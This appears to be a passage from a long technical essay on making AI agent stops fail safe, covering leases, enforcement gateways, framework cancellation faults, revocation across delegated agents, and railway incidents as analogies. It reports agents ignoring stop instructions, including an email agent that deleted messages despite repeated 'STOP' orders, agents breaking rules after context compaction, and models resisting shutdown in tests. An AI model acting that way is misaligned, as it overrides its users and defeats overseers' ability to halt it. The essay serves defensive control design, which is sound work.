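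With a smaller allowance, an agent must request permission more often. Parakhin estimates that 2 per cent of operations need a new check when the allowance is 50, and 10 per cent when it is ten. The allowance applies to one credential, so an agent that holds several, or shares work among sub-agents, can do more in total. It also limits only the number of actions, not their severity. Fifty payments could empty an account, and an agent that wanted to cause harm could choose the worst fifty. The invoice gateway therefore also needs a spending limit.

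### The lease calculation for the invoice agent

Suppose the operator's office renews the invoice agent's 35-second lease every ten seconds and stops renewing it when the operator orders a halt. The agent makes a payment every six seconds. If the halt message is lost, the agent can keep paying until its lease expires. If a renewal arrived just before the halt, the agent has 35 seconds left, enough for about six payments. If the next renewal was almost due, it has about 25 seconds left, enough for about four.

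The rate of false stops depends on how many renewals in a row the agent can miss. After a successful renewal at second 0, the next ones are due at seconds 10, 20 and 30. If the network loses all three, the lease runs out at second 35, before the renewal due at second 40. If each renewal independently has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million, the same as the chance of losing all three copies of a stop command.

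Each agent should receive 8,640 renewals a day, or 8.64 million across 1,000 agents. At that volume, there would be roughly nine false stops a day. Most would last about five seconds if the gateway lets the agent resume as soon as a renewal arrives.

Other lease lengths give very different results with the same ten-second renewals:

| Lease | Payments after a lost halt, at most | Losses in a row that cause a false stop | False stops a day across 1,000 agents |
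|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 3 | 1 | About 86,000 |
| 25 seconds | 5 | 2 | About 860 |
| 35 seconds | 6 | 3 | About 9 |
| 45 seconds | 8 | 4 | About 1 every 12 days |

Waiting ten more seconds before stopping would allow one or two extra payments, and it would make false stops about a hundred times rarer if networks lost messages independently. But a restarting router or a cut cable loses every message for as long as the fault lasts, and it usually affects many agents at once.

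The same average loss of 1 per cent amounts to 864 seconds of silence a day. Its effect on 1,000 agents with 35-second leases and a shared link depends on how that silence is divided:

| How the losses occur | False stops a day | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 9 | About 5 seconds |
| In outages of 5 seconds, spread over the day | None | None |
| In outages of 60 seconds | About 14,400 | About 35 seconds |
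| In one outage of 864 seconds | 1,000 | About 14 minutes |

The average loss rate is almost no help in predicting which of these an operator will face. The designer needs a record of how long outages last and how many agents each one affects. An agent that renews every ten seconds needs a lease of about 75 seconds to keep working through a 60-second outage, which allows up to 13 payments after a lost halt. It needs a lease of nearly 15 minutes to keep working through the 864-second outage, which allows about 150 payments. A second link can help without lengthening the lease, but only if it shares no cable, power supply or provider with the first.

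### A lease on the chip

The operator of a data centre could also put a lease on the chips that run the agent. Nitzberg's keep-alive signal would be a lease of this kind, renewed every minute.

How often lost messages stop a chip depends heavily on how long its licence lasts. If the licence is renewed every minute and lasts just over a minute, one lost message stops the chip. At 1 per cent independent loss, each chip would stop about 14 times a day. A licence that lasts three and a half minutes would reduce this to about once in two years. But a large computation may need 10,000 chips at once, and together they would still have about 14 stops a day. If the computation needs every chip to continue, each stop would interrupt all of it.

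A chip licence would work even if the agent's software ignored every order, because software cannot run on a stopped chip. But it would also stop every harmless program on the same chip and, like other stops, would not stop work the agent had already passed to other machines.

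## Where the stop is enforced

A lease has no effect unless some component, called an enforcement point, checks it and can refuse to act after it expires. An agent's actions pass through several places where designers could put an enforcement point. The table lists these places from the model outwards, using the invoice agent as the example. An agent framework is ready-made code for building the program around a model, including its loop, tools and approval steps.

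| Enforcement point | How it stops a payment | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It does not ask for the payment | Anything the model asks for anyway |
| The agent framework | It pauses or ends the run | Tools that are already running |
| A gateway outside the framework | It refuses to pass the payment on | Payments sent by another route |
| The bank | It rejects the payment or the credential | Payments it has already accepted |
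| The computing hardware | It stops running the agent | Work the agent has handed to other machines |
| The electricity supply | It shuts down the hardware | The same work, and any machine with backup power |

### The model and the framework

Models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the default cannot depend on the model's cooperation. A cooperative model can also lose an instruction from its context, the text it is working from, and its caution varies from one attempt to the next. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same task 100 times. The model took the one action with real consequences in 80 runs, and in the other 20 it looked up the information but skipped that action.

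Khan's main subject is the frameworks. They let an operator pause a run until a person approves something, cancel the run, or end it after a time limit. Khan wrote down what an operator would reasonably expect of these controls:

1. Between a pause for approval and the decision, no action that needs control takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a paused run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
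4. After the operator sees that a run has stopped or timed out, nothing further from that run takes effect.

No vendor formally promises all four clauses. Khan infers them from the controls' names and documentation, and describes any shortfall as a mismatch with expectations, not necessarily a bug.

Khan tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that contained no model. Each action in these programs wrote a log entry at the point where a real email or payment would have become irrevocable. None of the frameworks met the whole contract.

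| Control | What took effect anyway | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | An action on a parallel branch, before the decision | LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents SDK |
| Resuming after approval | An action from before the pause, for a second time | LangGraph and LangGraph.js |
| Cancellation | An action that was under way when the operator cancelled | All six |
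| Time limit | An action that was under way when time ran out | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework and CrewAI |

CrewAI, the sixth framework, does not appear in the first row because it asks for a person's opinion only after a tool has run.

In the pause test, a request for approval and an action sit on parallel branches of the same step. Suppose the invoice agent detects that a supplier has changed its bank details. It requests a manager's approval of the new details on one branch and pays the supplier's latest invoice on the other. The framework suspends the approval branch, but the other branch continues and makes the payment. A faster reply from the manager wouldn't stop the payment, because it goes through before the framework can accept a decision.

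Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in a later step. A LangGraph developer can therefore make the pause work by putting an approval directly before every action that needs one. An operator who sees only a "paused" label cannot tell whether the developer has done this.

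Cancellation fails because the framework stops waiting for a tool but doesn't stop the tool itself. If the tool runs in a separate thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest, it can finish making a payment after the operator's screen shows the run as cancelled. In JavaScript, this happened even without a separate thread, because the language can't interrupt this kind of operation once it has begun.

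Some of the frameworks avoid some of these faults. Three frameworks record completed work and do not repeat it when they resume. The OpenAI Agents SDK will not start if a developer sets a time limit on a tool that the SDK cannot interrupt.

Khan also tried Temporal, a system for running workflows that survive crashes. It did not repeat completed actions, but a parallel action still took effect while another branch waited for approval, which is consistent with Temporal's documentation. Temporal delivers a cancellation to a running tool only in reply to a heartbeat, so a tool that sent regular heartbeats received the cancellation and stopped. Without heartbeats, the same tool finished its action after the caller had seen the run cancelled.

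To see whether real models would trigger the pause fault, Khan had four of them plan each of three tasks 100 times and ran the plans in LangGraph. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's chat model for none.

This rate does not represent ordinary use, because Khan chose the three tasks to encourage models to request a consequential action and a harmless lookup together. The test workflow ran the action in parallel with the approval request instead of after it, so every such plan led to a leak. On a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, none of the 71 batches of tool calls in which GPT-4o and Claude requested a consequential action also contained a lookup. But nine of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained two or more consequential actions. When a task called for two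 separate actions, such as releasing software and announcing the release, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

User reports are largely consistent with this. Khan found 13 relevant incidents in the frameworks' public issue trackers, including runs that restarted from the beginning and one that ran to completion after it was cancelled. But nobody had reported an action that took effect while they were deciding whether to allow it. Such cases may be rare, or the people affected may have blamed the tool.

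### A gateway outside the framework

A framework with parallel branches can make every branch wait for the approval, or it can check each action at the moment it would take effect. If it does neither, actions will leak. Khan built a separate program, SoundGate, to do the checking. A tool sends it the identity of the run and a name for the action, and acts only if SoundGate releases the action. SoundGate goes through its checks in a fixed order:

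1. If the operator has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has released the same action before, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The framework may still leave a thread running after a cancellation, but any payment the thread attempts must now pass through SoundGate, which blocks it. When Khan sent the actions from the same 1,200 runs through SoundGate, none took effect during the pause. In 20 customer-service conversations, SoundGate also released all 20 legitimate changes that the agent submitted, with a typical delay of about a thousandth of a second.

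These results depend on what security engineers call complete mediation: every action with an outside effect has to go through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to the gate, that tool can act without going through it, and the system fails open. The old bank key in the comparison with Clapham Junction is another route around the gate.

Khan's stronger arrangement uses the operating system to block all network traffic from the tools except traffic to SoundGate. If the developer forgets to route a tool through SoundGate, that tool gets an error the first time it tries to reach the bank, so the system fails closed and somebody will probably notice the mistake. Tools can also have effects through shared files or memory, which need separate blocks.

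The gate may crash or become unreachable. Khan requires tools to refuse to act in that case, since otherwise any outage would let actions bypass the gate. In one test, Khan killed the SoundGate process, and the next action did not run. After a restart, SoundGate reloaded its records from disk and still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash.

A partition between the operator and the gate is harder to handle. SoundGate treats a run as cancelled only after it receives a cancellation message, so if that message is lost, it keeps releasing every action that needs no approval. Actions that need approval stay on hold. For all actions to fail closed, the gate would also need a lease from the operator.

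A held action could wait indefinitely if nobody answers. Khan's solution is a timer that sends a rejection after a set period. The rejection stands even if an approval arrives later, so a delayed message cannot trigger an action that everyone believes was rejected.

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a similar gateway with a general default rule that an action may run only if the gateway has explicitly authorised it. The action does not run if the policy is missing, the information needed for a decision is unavailable or the system fails. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults governed who may have access to what. Fatmi applies it to each action, arguing that an identity system can establish that the agent is allowed to make payments but not whether this payment should go ahead now.

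In Faramesh, the authorisation is a signed permit for one exact action under one version of the policy, and the tool rejects any action without a matching permit. A permit issued before a policy change is therefore invalid afterwards. This check does not help if the gateway's copy of the policy is out of date, as in the comparison with Wenzhou, because the gateway would issue new permits under the old policy.

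Fatmi reports that the gateway denied or postponed all 200 actions in trials with timeouts or an active kill switch, and that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool succeeded without a permit. But the paper also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993, which by its own definition means that seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes these to faults introduced on purpose. All the tests ran on one computer and used tools built to require a permit, which a real bank would not ask for.

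### Cancelling work that another system has accepted

A gateway can block an action only before it passes through. Once another company's system has accepted a task, the operator depends on that system to stop it. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and hand work to other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that both protocols have a cancel operation but treat it as a request. MCP changes the task's recorded state and allows the systems involved to update later to match it, while A2A specifies only an attempt to cancel.

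The protocols could hardly guarantee more, because by the time a cancellation arrives, the remote system may have queued the job, given credentials to another program or made an irreversible payment. An acknowledgement shows that the remote system accepted the request or tried to act on it, but not what has stopped.

Zhu and Wang give an example in which the work continues even though every sign available to the operator is reassuring. Two sources of authority, A and B, which could be two departments of one company, share a remote worker program.

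1. Under A's authority, an agent places a job in a queue that survives crashes, and makes a reservation with a provider.
2. The operator cancels the agent's task and receives a successful response.
3. The operator revokes the agent's token.
4. The agent's process exits.
5. The worker takes the job from the queue and turns the reservation into a real transaction.

Every component has worked as designed. The queue accepted the job while the token was still valid, and nothing checks the token again before the transaction. The operator could delete the worker, but that would also end its legitimate work for B.

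They propose placing a check, called a fence, at the last point where each service can still refuse an action. A's authority carries a version number. When the operator retires that number, every service with a fence rejects any action that relies on it. Each service also has to account for what it accepted before its fence was in place, and for jobs in transit. If jobs in transit were left out, two queues could both be correctly reported as empty while a job was moving from one to the other. B's work continues, and the worker may finish one of A's jobs only if B has separately authorised it.

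Zhu and Wang tested the idea with a worker that acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted an already scheduled action. The action took effect in both cases that relied on cancellation alone, and also when they retired the authority without installing a fence. With the fence in place, the service rejected the action in both cases, and again after a restart and when the attempt came from a process with an outdated copy of the records. The action was only a record on the researchers' own machine, so the tests support the logic of the design but don't show that any bank or cloud provider has such a fence.

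The system reports one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that complete evidence rules out any new action under the retired authority.
- *Not-Quiescent* means that the evidence shows something still active, such as a job in a queue.
- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

Missing evidence never counts as a stop, no matter how long the operator waits or how often the system retries. In the invoice example, the clerk would take over only after a verdict of Quiescent. However, a single provider whose queue can't be inspected or blocked can keep the verdict at Indeterminate, perhaps permanently. A Quiescent verdict also does not mean that payments the bank accepted before its fence was in place have been or can be reversed.

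A revocation can fail even after a receiver confirms it, if it never reaches the enforcement point. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up eight gateways that each held a cached copy of an agent's permission. They sent a revocation to two receivers, each responsible for forwarding it to four gateways. Both receivers stored and confirmed the message, but the researchers had cut one receiver off from its gateways. Those four gateways kept using the old permission, and 112 of 225 test calls took effect.

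The 112 calls were all the calls assigned to the four gateways, so the figure does not measure how often such faults occur. The fault matters to an operator because the sender's records looked the same as they would have after a complete success. The researchers therefore accept a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the change and a separate check has found no effects during a set period.

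A repeat of the test used an agent that chose each step based on the last result. After a normal revocation, the agent tried 31 more calls, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which produced 145 effects. A short lease on the cached permissions would have limited the damage.

### Which agents should lose their authority

When agents delegate to one another, withdrawing one agent's authority raises the question of which other agents should stop. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows how common methods stop too many agents (over-revocation) or too few (under-revocation).

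In their example the operator delegates to agents A and B, both of them delegate to C, and C delegates to D:

operator → A → C → D

operator → B → C → D

Suppose the operator withdraws the delegation from A to C. C still has valid authority through B, so no agent should stop. A system that revokes C and everything below it would stop C and D unnecessarily.

Without B, a single chain runs from the operator through A and C to D. When the operator withdraws the delegation from A to C, both C and D should stop. But if D belongs to another company, a system that can detect only its own company's agents will stop C and leave D running.

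Under VERA's rule, an agent keeps its authority as long as at least one chain of valid delegations leads to it from the operator. The system compares which agents it can reach before and after a withdrawal, and revokes the authority of those it can no longer reach. It has to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. In the first graph, withdrawing only A's or only B's delegation to C stops no agent. If the operator withdraws both and the system evaluates each separately, it will stop no agent, although C and D have lost all their authority.

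In the researchers' own LangGraph trials, 13 of 25 combinations of workflow and input had shared agents. The rule assumes that any one delegation is enough, so it would be wrong for an agent that needs approval from both A and B. It also doesn't specify how the agents learn of the withdrawal.

In railway terms, over-revocation is a right-side (safe) failure and under-revocation a wrong-side (unsafe) one, which suggests that an operator in a hurry should err on the side of stopping too much. The rule is also meant for ending a single working relationship. If C itself is malfunctioning, the operator needs to stop C regardless of what B has authorised.

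### Hardware and electricity

A hardware-level stop can cover anything from a single chip to a whole data centre, and Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a broader stop disrupts more unrelated work. Whoever orders the stop also has to find out where the problem is coming from, who operates the machines, how to contact that operator and how to verify that the stop has worked.

Neither federal nor state officials in the United States could both quickly and lawfully stop a rogue AI by cutting its electricity, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper published in October (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go through the courts.

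The paper puts disconnection from the grid last in a series of six measures, because it is the costliest and least precise. The earlier ones can fail for quite ordinary reasons:

- Nobody is monitoring the agent closely enough to notice a problem.
- Nobody has a full list of the credentials that the agent holds.
- The developer shuts down its own copies of the model, but others are running on machines it does not control.
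- The data centre's operator is unwilling to act, or nobody can get hold of them.
- Officials try to disconnect the site from the internet, which means reaching many private companies, and they miss one connection.

Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run an agent are smaller, more numerous and less conspicuous than those that could train one. In the paper's main example, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The model's original developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, because cutting the power at one site is unlikely to stop an agent that can.

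Even with the right building and a valid order, cutting the grid connection may not turn the machines off. Data centres have backup power so that a grid failure does not interrupt service to their customers, and the paper cites two recent events in which it kept them running after they lost their grid connection. This is the reverse of Robinson's track circuit, in which a loss of current set the signal to danger. To stop the agent, somebody would have to shut off the backup supply too, which would probably require the operator's cooperation. If the operator were willing to help, officials would have had little need to cut the grid connection.

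Colgan and colleagues regard grid disconnection as at best a weak backstop, most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In a far graver emergency, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues also say that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The default is to fail open, because the power stays on while an order is delayed in court or on its way to the utility.

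## Restrictions and late messages: ordering, expiry and restart

A lost restriction is harder to notice than a lost halt. Suppose the operator of the invoice agent discovers that somebody is sending false invoices and lowers the cap on each payment from £5,000 to £500, but the message never arrives. The agent goes on paying ten invoices a minute. Because it is still supposed to pay invoices, the only sign of trouble is that some payments exceed £500. If the operator had sent a halt instead, any later payment would be wrong.

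A default that reacts to silence doesn't help either, because the link may lose one message while heartbeats still arrive and the lease is still renewed. To detect the problem, somebody has to compare payments with the cap the operator intended, since the gateway still holds the old one.

### Expiry works in opposite directions

A time limit makes a permission safer, because the agent can do less once the permission expires, but it makes a restriction more dangerous, because expiry lets the agent do more.

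Let *P* be the set of actions the permission allows, and *R* the set the restriction leaves open. The agent may do only what is in both sets, *P* ∩ *R*. If the permission expires, the agent may do nothing. If the restriction expires or never arrives, the agent may do everything in *P*, including the payments the operator wanted to prevent.

The remedy is to put the limit inside the permission, so that *P* ∩ *R* travels as one message. The invoice agent then holds a 35-second lease to make payments of up to £500 each. To lower the cap from £5,000 to £500, the operator changes the figure in the next renewal. If that renewal is lost, the old lease still expires within 35 seconds, and the agent can make at most six more payments under the old cap, worth up to £30,000 in total. If the restriction were sent separately and lost, the agent could keep paying up to £5,000 every six seconds until somebody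 noticed.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built leases of this kind into *HearthNet*, a system of AI agents that control a smart home. A root agent approves each command by issuing a short lease, which names the device, the permitted operation and the allowed range of settings. A lease might let an agent set the lights, but only below 60 per cent brightness. The software that controls the device rejects any command whose lease is missing, has expired or does not cover it.

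The limits also have to stay intact when one system translates them for another. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would send anything to anyone.

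When the link fails, an agent with a combined permission loses the power to make small, harmless payments along with the large ones. The operator could instead issue two permissions, one for payments of up to £500 that lasts a day and one for payments of up to £5,000 that lasts 35 seconds. In a partition, the agent would soon be limited to small payments. But the day-long permission would stay in force even if a halt command were lost, so it would also need a limit on the total amount paid.

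### The Cambrian line, October 2017

On the morning of 20 October 2017, a train in north Wales passed through a 30 km/h speed restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was there because people using a level crossing needed more time to see trains coming. If they could see 200 metres along the track, for example, they would have 24 seconds' warning at 30 km/h but nine at 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The account below follows RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

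The line had used ETCS level 2 since 2011, without lineside signals or signs for temporary speed restrictions. Drivers relied on the display in the cab, which showed the permitted speed sent by the radio block centre. Seven temporary restrictions were in force, all at level crossings.

Just after 23:00 the previous evening, a train had requested a stretch of track that the radio block centre had already assigned to another train. The centre's software responded to the conflict by restarting itself, as its designers intended. This happened 10 to 12 times a year. During the restart, the centre issued no movement authorities to the three trains in the area, so permission to move failed closed. The speed restrictions failed open:

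1. The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but temporary ones in memory that did not. A separate server was supposed to send the temporary restrictions again.
2. The part of the server's program that did this had stopped, probably because of a corrupted entry in its database. The centre received no restrictions and proceeded as if there were none.
3. The same part of the program was supposed to tell the signallers' screen what the centre held. The screen received no update and went on showing the restrictions from before the restart, marked with green flags.
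4. Other parts of the program continued to check the links to the screen and to the centre every half second. Both links worked, so no alarm sounded.

Signallers had to compare the restrictions on the screen with a printed list before letting trains run again. They matched, and the software had wrongly enabled the button for resuming service. Normal working resumed at about 23:19.

The next morning, three trains passed over the affected line without their drivers reporting anything. The driver of the fourth went through the restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 10:02, and then reported a fault with the cab display. A technician restarted the equipment several times without success. Staff then deleted the server's database, typed in all the restrictions again and sent a test train to check them. Normal service resumed at 15:50. The recovery also destroyed the records that could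 have confirmed the corruption, so RAIB calls corruption only the probable cause.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had relied on the signallers' check to bring the reloading of restrictions up to the highest of four standard safety levels. The check could do this only if the screen got its information independently of the reloading process, but the written requirements did not say so. On a French high-speed line for which Ansaldo STS was developing the same equipment, engineers had moved temporary restrictions into memory that survived a restart. The company considered this unnecessary on the Cambrian lines because the signallers checked the screen.

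RAIB made five recommendations:

- Network Rail should adopt a mandatory procedure for its own part in buying and checking safety-critical software.
- Hitachi STS, which had absorbed Ansaldo STS, should review how it designs and checks such software, including its protection against corrupted data.
- Network Rail should improve how the industry records software failures and learns from them.
- Network Rail and Hitachi STS should preserve the data needed to investigate any future failure on the line.
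- Hitachi STS should make sure that the radio block centre holds the correct temporary restrictions after a restart, without relying on staff procedures.

The equipment has kept temporary restrictions in permanent memory since May 2022, according to Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator.

The radio messages had followed the design rule, since each movement authority included the speed limits that applied to it. The failure occurred one step earlier, when the computer that wrote the authorities treated a list that had not arrived as an empty list. An agent's permission server could fail in the same way if it restarted, failed to load the £500 cap and began issuing leases without it. To prevent this, the server should issue nothing until it receives either a complete list of restrictions or an explicit message that there are none.

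The incident also shows why a restriction that stands alone should not expire. Under industry standards, a temporary speed restriction does not normally last more than six months, but the ones on the Cambrian line dated from 2014 to 2016. If the software had deleted them after six months, trains would have approached the crossings at full speed even though the view of the track had not improved.

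### The inbox that was too large

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI assistants. Yue told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting email.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshots. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent continued to run commands. One command contained the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she stopped the agent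 by killing all the processes on that computer, and that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary because a model can work from only a limited amount of text. The instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the instruction disappeared in the process.

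When she later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her explanation, but it is weak evidence because her question had just repeated the instruction.

Experiments support her explanation, at least as a common way for this to happen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They told an agent to suggest deletions and wait for approval. After compaction, they told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait for approval. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

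In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models with rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. None broke a rule while the full text was available. After compaction replaced the text with a summary, they broke the rules in 30 per cent of trials. To check whether the missing rule or the long session was responsible, Chen edited the summaries for one model. It broke the rule in 60 per cent of trials when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen restored it. Chen deliberately used short summaries, and longer ones lost fewer rules.

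Compaction tends to preserve the task and drop the limits on it, because the summary is meant to keep the work going. In real sessions with coding agents, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than specifications of what to build. The agent then has the permission *P* without the restriction *R*, and has no sign that anything is missing.

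Instructions are more likely to survive compaction when they are kept out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy each user instruction of this kind into a separate list, which they attached to the summary. The list retained over 90 per cent of the instructions, compared with 17 per cent on average for ordinary compaction. Chen found no loss when the rule was in the system message, which compaction leaves unchanged.

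Restrictions can also be lost from an agent's long-term memory. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which memory systems condensed an agent's memories and kept a claim but lost the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with what it could authorise eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

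These remedies preserve the text of a restriction, but a model can still disregard it, as in the 13 sessions where the agent deleted emails just after rereading the instruction. Yue's agent held a credential that allowed deletion, and its only restraint was a written instruction to wait. With read-only access to the inbox, the agent could have made the same suggestions but could not have deleted anything. Her stop messages, also sent by chat, likewise worked only if the model obeyed them.

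### An old "resume" after a newer "halt"

Messages that arrive in the wrong order can also cause harm. In this example, the operator numbers every command, and the gateway stores the highest number it has accepted.

| Time | Event | Gateway that ignores the numbers | Gateway that checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Halt 7 arrives | Stops payments | Stops payments |
| 12:01 | The operator sends resume 8, which the network delays | Still stopped | Still stopped |
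| 12:02 | The operator finds another false invoice and sends halt 9, which arrives at once | Still stopped | Still stopped, and remembers 9 |
| 12:04 | Resume 8 arrives | Restarts payments | Rejects 8 because it is lower than 9 |

Without the check, the agent resumes payments two minutes after the operator's latest order to stop, even though no message was lost. Timestamps could serve the same purpose, but only if the clocks of everyone who can send commands agree.

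The gateway cannot use message numbers to detect a newer message that has not arrived. If the network loses halt 9, the gateway has no reason to reject resume 8. An expiry time on the resume command covers this case. If the command is valid for one minute after the operator sends it, the gateway discards it at 12:04 whether or not halt 9 arrived. The halt should have no expiry time, for the same reason that a restriction should not.

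If each command describes only a change, losing one can leave a restriction unenforced. Suppose command 10 sets the £500 cap, command 11 blocks a supplier, and the network loses command 10. The gateway accepts 11 and never applies the cap. To prevent this, the gateway can refuse payments whenever it detects a gap in the command numbers, until the missing command arrives. A simpler method is for every command to state all the current limits. Command 11 then contains both the cap and the blocked supplier, so the gateway can enforce both once 11 arrives, even if command 10 is lost.

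Numbering becomes unreliable when the computer that assigns the numbers fails. Suppose it crashes after sending command 11, and the backup that replaces it has a record only of commands up to 9. The backup would number its next halt 10, and the gateway would reject it as old. An epoch, a second number that rises each time a different computer takes control, solves this. The gateway compares epochs first, so it accepts the backup's first command (epoch 2, number 1) even after receiving epoch 1, number 11. If the original computer then recovers and sends epoch 1, number 12, the gateway rejects it. The method works only if no two computers can use the same epoch.

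The same check protects against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again. A digital signature shows that the operator wrote yesterday's resume command, but not that the command still applies. The gateway rejects the copy because its number is not higher than the last one accepted. The signature has to cover the epoch and the number, or an attacker could attach new ones to an old command.

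HearthNet uses a version of the household's shared records in place of a command number. In one demonstration, Zhan and colleagues restarted an agent, which then tried to repeat a command from before the restart. The root agent refused because the records had changed since then. In tests with four agents and about ten devices, the system rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, without rejecting any valid command. Zhan and colleagues assumed that agents might crash but would not deceive, and they did not test deliberate replay attacks.

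### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Suppose the invoice agent asks the bank to pay £4,000 and the connection fails before the bank replies. The bank may have made the payment, or it may never have received the request. If the operator now halts the agent, the halt prevents another attempt but does not show whether the first one went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, the permission for it and its unknown outcome until the bank can confirm the result.

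Until then, the gateway should count the payment as possibly made. If the agent has a total limit of £10,000, only £6,000 is left. A clerk who takes over also has to wait for the bank's answer before paying that invoice, or the supplier may be paid twice.

Salas proposes giving each payment its own identifier, which makes a repeated request safe if the bank recognises duplicates. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, such as splitting the payment in two or using a different tool. The new requests then have new identifiers, so the bank does not recognise them as duplicates. One solution is for the gateway to derive the identifier from the invoice, so that every attempt to pay that invoice counts as the same payment.

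Zhou and Zhang propose that agents sharing work each reserve part of their common limit before acting, so that together they don't exceed it. The system has to check the limit and make the reservation in a single step. Otherwise, two agents could both reserve the last permitted purchase.

### What should survive a restart

A restart can cancel a halt by accident. If the gateway keeps the halt only in working memory, a power cut erases it. Many servers also run a supervising program that restarts any program that stops, so an operator who kills the agent's process may find it running again seconds later.

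The gateway should write a halt to permanent storage before acknowledging it. Only a deliberate reset by an authorised person should clear the halt, as an ETCS emergency stop stays in force until the signaller revokes it. The reset needs a new command number so that an old reset cannot clear a newer halt. After the reset, the agent should stay idle until the operator issues a fresh permission, so that the operator can check the limits before work resumes.

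The gateway should treat its other records according to what losing them would allow:

| Record | After a restart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Halts | Keep | A crash does not show that the reason for the halt has gone |
| Restrictions | Keep | Losing one lets the agent do more |
| Highest epoch and command number | Keep | Otherwise an old resume command would look new |
| Payments with an unknown outcome | Keep | Otherwise the agent might pay them again |
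| Leases | Discard | The gateway may not know how long it was off |
| Unused approvals | Discard | The operator may have changed them during the outage |

Stored records can be missing or corrupt, as they probably were on the Cambrian line. A restarted gateway should therefore begin with no permission to make payments and a cap of zero. It can raise the cap only after it has read its own records, obtained the current limits from the operator's system and confirmed that they match. If it cannot read a record, it should use the strictest possible value.

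Stewart's letter gives an example from HS1, the high-speed rail line between London and the Channel Tunnel. If a route-control computer there restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area. Staff can also set a speed restriction with a switch in a lineside equipment room and padlock the switch in position, so that no power cut or software fault can remove the restriction.

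Starting with the narrowest permissions adds work to every restart. After the Cambrian incident, staff at first had to type in every speed restriction by hand and send a test train over the line each time the radio block centre restarted. They later replaced this with a second restart and an independent check of the data. An operator with hundreds of agents could not do either by hand after every crash and would have to automate the recovery. The automated check needs its own source of information so that it does not fail together with the reloading process it checks, as the signallers' screen at Machynlleth did.

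## When stopping is itself dangerous

A halt can cause an accident even if it reaches the right gateway and remains in force after every restart, because some systems are more dangerous stopped than running. Failing closed assumes that a stopped system is in a safe state, meaning one it can stay in without causing harm. A stopped train is usually in a safe state, but not if it has stopped in the wrong place or if something has to keep working to hold it still.

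### Passenger alarms

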